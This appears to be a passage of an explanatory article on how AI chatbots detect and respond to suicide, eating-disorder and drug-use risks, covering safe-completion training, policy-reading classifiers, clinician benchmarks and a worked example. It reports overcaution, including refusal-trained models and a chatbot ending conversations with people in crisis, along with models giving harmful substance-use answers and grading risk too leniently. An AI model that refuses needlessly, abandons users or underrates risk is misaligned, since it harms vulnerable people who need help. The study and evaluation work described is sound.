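To compare the methods, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their safety training. On 2,000 real prompts about illegal or harmful activity, human raters judged 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87 per cent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30 per cent. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, automated graders rated the two models about equally safe and the safe-completion model about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale.

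GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious than those of o3, which didn't have this training. Fifteen per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers about biological risk could have led to moderate or severe harm, compared with 43 per cent of o3's. GPT-5 was more capable in other ways, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

These results suggest that a model can often answer general questions about biology without giving dangerous detail. But a vaccine researcher who needs that detail would still have to apply for trusted access. The method also checks only one answer at a time, so it doesn't stop an attacker from combining several answers that are harmless on their own into something dangerous.

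OpenAI's evaluation covered illegal activity, erotic content, hate speech and private information, but not self-harm, eating disorders or personal drug use. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested safe completions on those omitted subjects and published its prompts in a report. When Stamatis and colleagues reused those prompts, GPT-5 still gave some harmful answers, most often about substance use. Judging outputs works only as well as the policy that defines which ones are safe, and that policy may not prohibit an ordinary diet plan.

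Researchers have since moved further from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to explain themselves and offer safer alternatives. It proposes keeping the refusal but making it more constructive. Companies' products still differed in early 2026. Saltz and Leibowicz found that ChatGPT offered grounding exercises as well as crisis lines. They also found that if a prompt was very likely to concern suicide or self-harm, Google's policy was for Gemini to redirect the user to crisis resources and not continue the conversation. They point out that ending a conversation may abandon someone in crisis, which can itself be harmful.

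### Classifiers that read a written policy

Detailed policies used to take a lot of work to enforce. A traditional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples, not from the policy the labellers followed. To split "self-harm" into suicide and disordered eating, a developer had to relabel examples and retrain the classifier.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as an alternative that anyone can download. A developer gives it a written policy and a message, and it returns a decision with its reasoning. To add a category, the developer writes another policy, which is especially helpful for rare harms with too few examples to train a classifier. The developer still needs enough examples to test the new policy.

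OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) measured how often the models applied several policies to the same text without a mistake. The larger model did so 46.3 per cent of the time, the smaller 43.6 per cent, and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner 52.2 per cent.

That is a harsh standard. If each text involved five policies and the errors were independent, 46.3 per cent would mean about 86 per cent accuracy on each policy. A 14 per cent error rate would be low enough to justify separate rules in the milder of the earlier invented examples, but far too high in the more severe one, where the limit was 4.7 per cent. OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and may be worth the effort for complex risks.

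Newer models have the same difficulty with complicated rules. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on policies that averaged about 20 rules each. The best, GPT-5.5, identified exactly which rules a conversation had broken in 54.0 per cent of cases when the rules were independent. Its score fell to 35.3 per cent when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions, and to 12.9 per cent when the policies also used invented concepts. The drop for exceptions is the most worrying for mental health, because harm-reduction policies depend on them. Such a policy has to permit a warning about mixing two drugs and forbid advice on making the mixture stronger.

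Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, trained a small model to check whether AI agents had followed a written policy. It was right 89.3 per cent of the time on the researchers' own test and 71.8 per cent on an outside test. Qwen3Guard, a classifier of similar size with fixed categories, scored 59.0 and 51.6 per cent, mainly because it missed most violations. Reading the policy helps when the rules change from one application to the next, but the drop on the outside test means a developer shouldn't assume the accuracy will carry over to messages from people in distress.

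Adding a category can also change how a model applies the existing ones. *LPG* (2026) describes a test in which researchers shuffled the rules in a policy without changing their content. One small model gave the same verdict only about 80 per cent of the time, or 89 per cent when it reasoned first. A developer who adds a paragraph on eating disorders should therefore also retest the rules on suicide.

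### Results at two levels

A nested taxonomy keeps a broad category and divides it into narrower ones. The system can use the broad label to raise an alarm and the narrow label to choose a response, and the developer can report results for both.

The narrow categories have to match the distinction that matters. OpenAI also tested gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot, although it advises against that use. On an older test that combined statements of self-harm intent with requests for instructions, the larger version scored slightly higher than the model it came from (1.000 versus 0.995). On a harder test with separate scores, it scored lower than the original model on both intent (0.864 versus 0.950) and instructions (0.831 versus 0.910). The decline probably became visible more because the questions were harder than because the scores were separate, and neither score distinguishes suicide from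 eating disorders.

Dividing a category also shows where the grading is weak. In the study of questions from an eating-disorder forum, the models did best at not helping people conceal symptoms. But when Wang and colleagues compared Claude's ratings with a clinical expert's, they found that Claude had rated the risk too low in 25 per cent of the judgements about concealment, compared with 11 per cent of those about excessive focus on the body. The models' good result on concealment may therefore be partly due to lenient grading.

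Clinicians have begun to write separate tests for single conditions. mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026) introduced mPACT, a set of benchmarks that began with suicide risk, eating disorders and misinformation. Clinicians write conversations of several turns with open or subtle signs of danger, then judge whether the model noticed the risk, understood it and responded well. Serious cases count for more. Wang and colleagues describe the eating-disorder test as covering people from those with symptoms too mild for a diagnosis to highly vulnerable patients.

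All the models did worse on eating disorders than on suicide, both overall and at avoiding harm. Danielle Schlosser, a co-founder of mpathic, told Axios (*AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, 2026) that many systems do fairly well when a risk is explicit but almost all struggled with subtler signs. She also said their advice tends to get worse in long conversations.

On suicide, mpathic praised GPT-5.2 for consistently avoiding harmful answers, but the same model did badly on the campaign group's prompts. In mPACT, clinicians play people at risk, while the campaign group's prompts are requests for dangerous information, so a developer needs both kinds of test.

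AI companies pay mpathic for advice on improving their models, including some that it tests, so it has a commercial interest in finding problems it can help solve. Having clinicians judge conversations is also slow and expensive, and drug use wasn't among the first three subjects.

### One message from start to finish

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "Haven't eaten since Sunday. The pills help. I just want to disappear for a bit." The pills might suppress hunger, and disappearing might mean getting thinner. The pills might instead be a drug the person takes to escape a bad week. Or the person might be thinking about suicide and have the means within reach.

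A broad detector should flag the message without choosing between these possibilities. It might estimate a probability of 0.5 for an eating disorder, 0.4 for risky drug use and 0.15 for suicidal thoughts. The probabilities can add up to more than 1 because one person may have several problems. If the system kept only the most likely label, it would discard the suicidal thoughts label, even though 0.15 is far above any sensible threshold for asking about suicide.

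In all three cases, the chatbot should first ask what the pills are, how many the person has taken and when, and whether they feel faint, confused or short of breath. If the answers suggest an overdose or another medical emergency, it should direct them to emergency services at once, even if it doesn't know why they took the pills.

If there is no emergency, the most useful question is what the pills help with. "Not feeling hungry" suggests an eating disorder, "getting through my shifts" suggests drug use, and "not being here any more" suggests suicide. The chatbot should also ask directly whether the person is thinking of killing themselves, because a suicidal person could truthfully give either of the first two answers.

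The chatbot can then respond differently to each risk. For an eating disorder, it would encourage a prompt physical check and avoid praising the fast or discussing weight targets. For drug use, it would warn about dangerous combinations and, if the person takes the pills every day, about stopping suddenly. For suicidal thoughts, it would help the person put the pills out of reach and involve someone else. If two answers apply, the chatbot should address the more urgent danger first, then the other.

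The person may answer only "idk, forget it". The chatbot then has to choose a response without knowing which problem it faces.

| Possible response | If suicidal | If an eating disorder | If drug use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say which symptoms need an ambulance | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Give numbers for a crisis line and a poison centre, and keep talking | Helps | Helps a little | Helps |
| Suggest a long run as a distraction | May help | May feed the illness | Risky with some drugs |
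| Say to throw away all the pills tonight | May help | May help | Dangerous if the person depends on them |

While the system is unsure, it should prefer responses that are safe in every column. It can suggest that someone else look after the pills for now, which puts them at a distance without telling the person to stop taking them. It should not give diet advice or information about doses.

The chatbot also shouldn't treat an evasive answer as a no. Saltz and Leibowicz note that some people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear being forced into hospital, and that a person can move towards or away from a crisis within a single conversation. The chatbot can explain why it asked and ask once more in plainer words. After that, more questions might drive the person away, so it should carry on talking while the detector keeps checking for all three risks. The developer should record the case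 as unresolved, because filing it under the most likely label would make the system look more accurate than it was.
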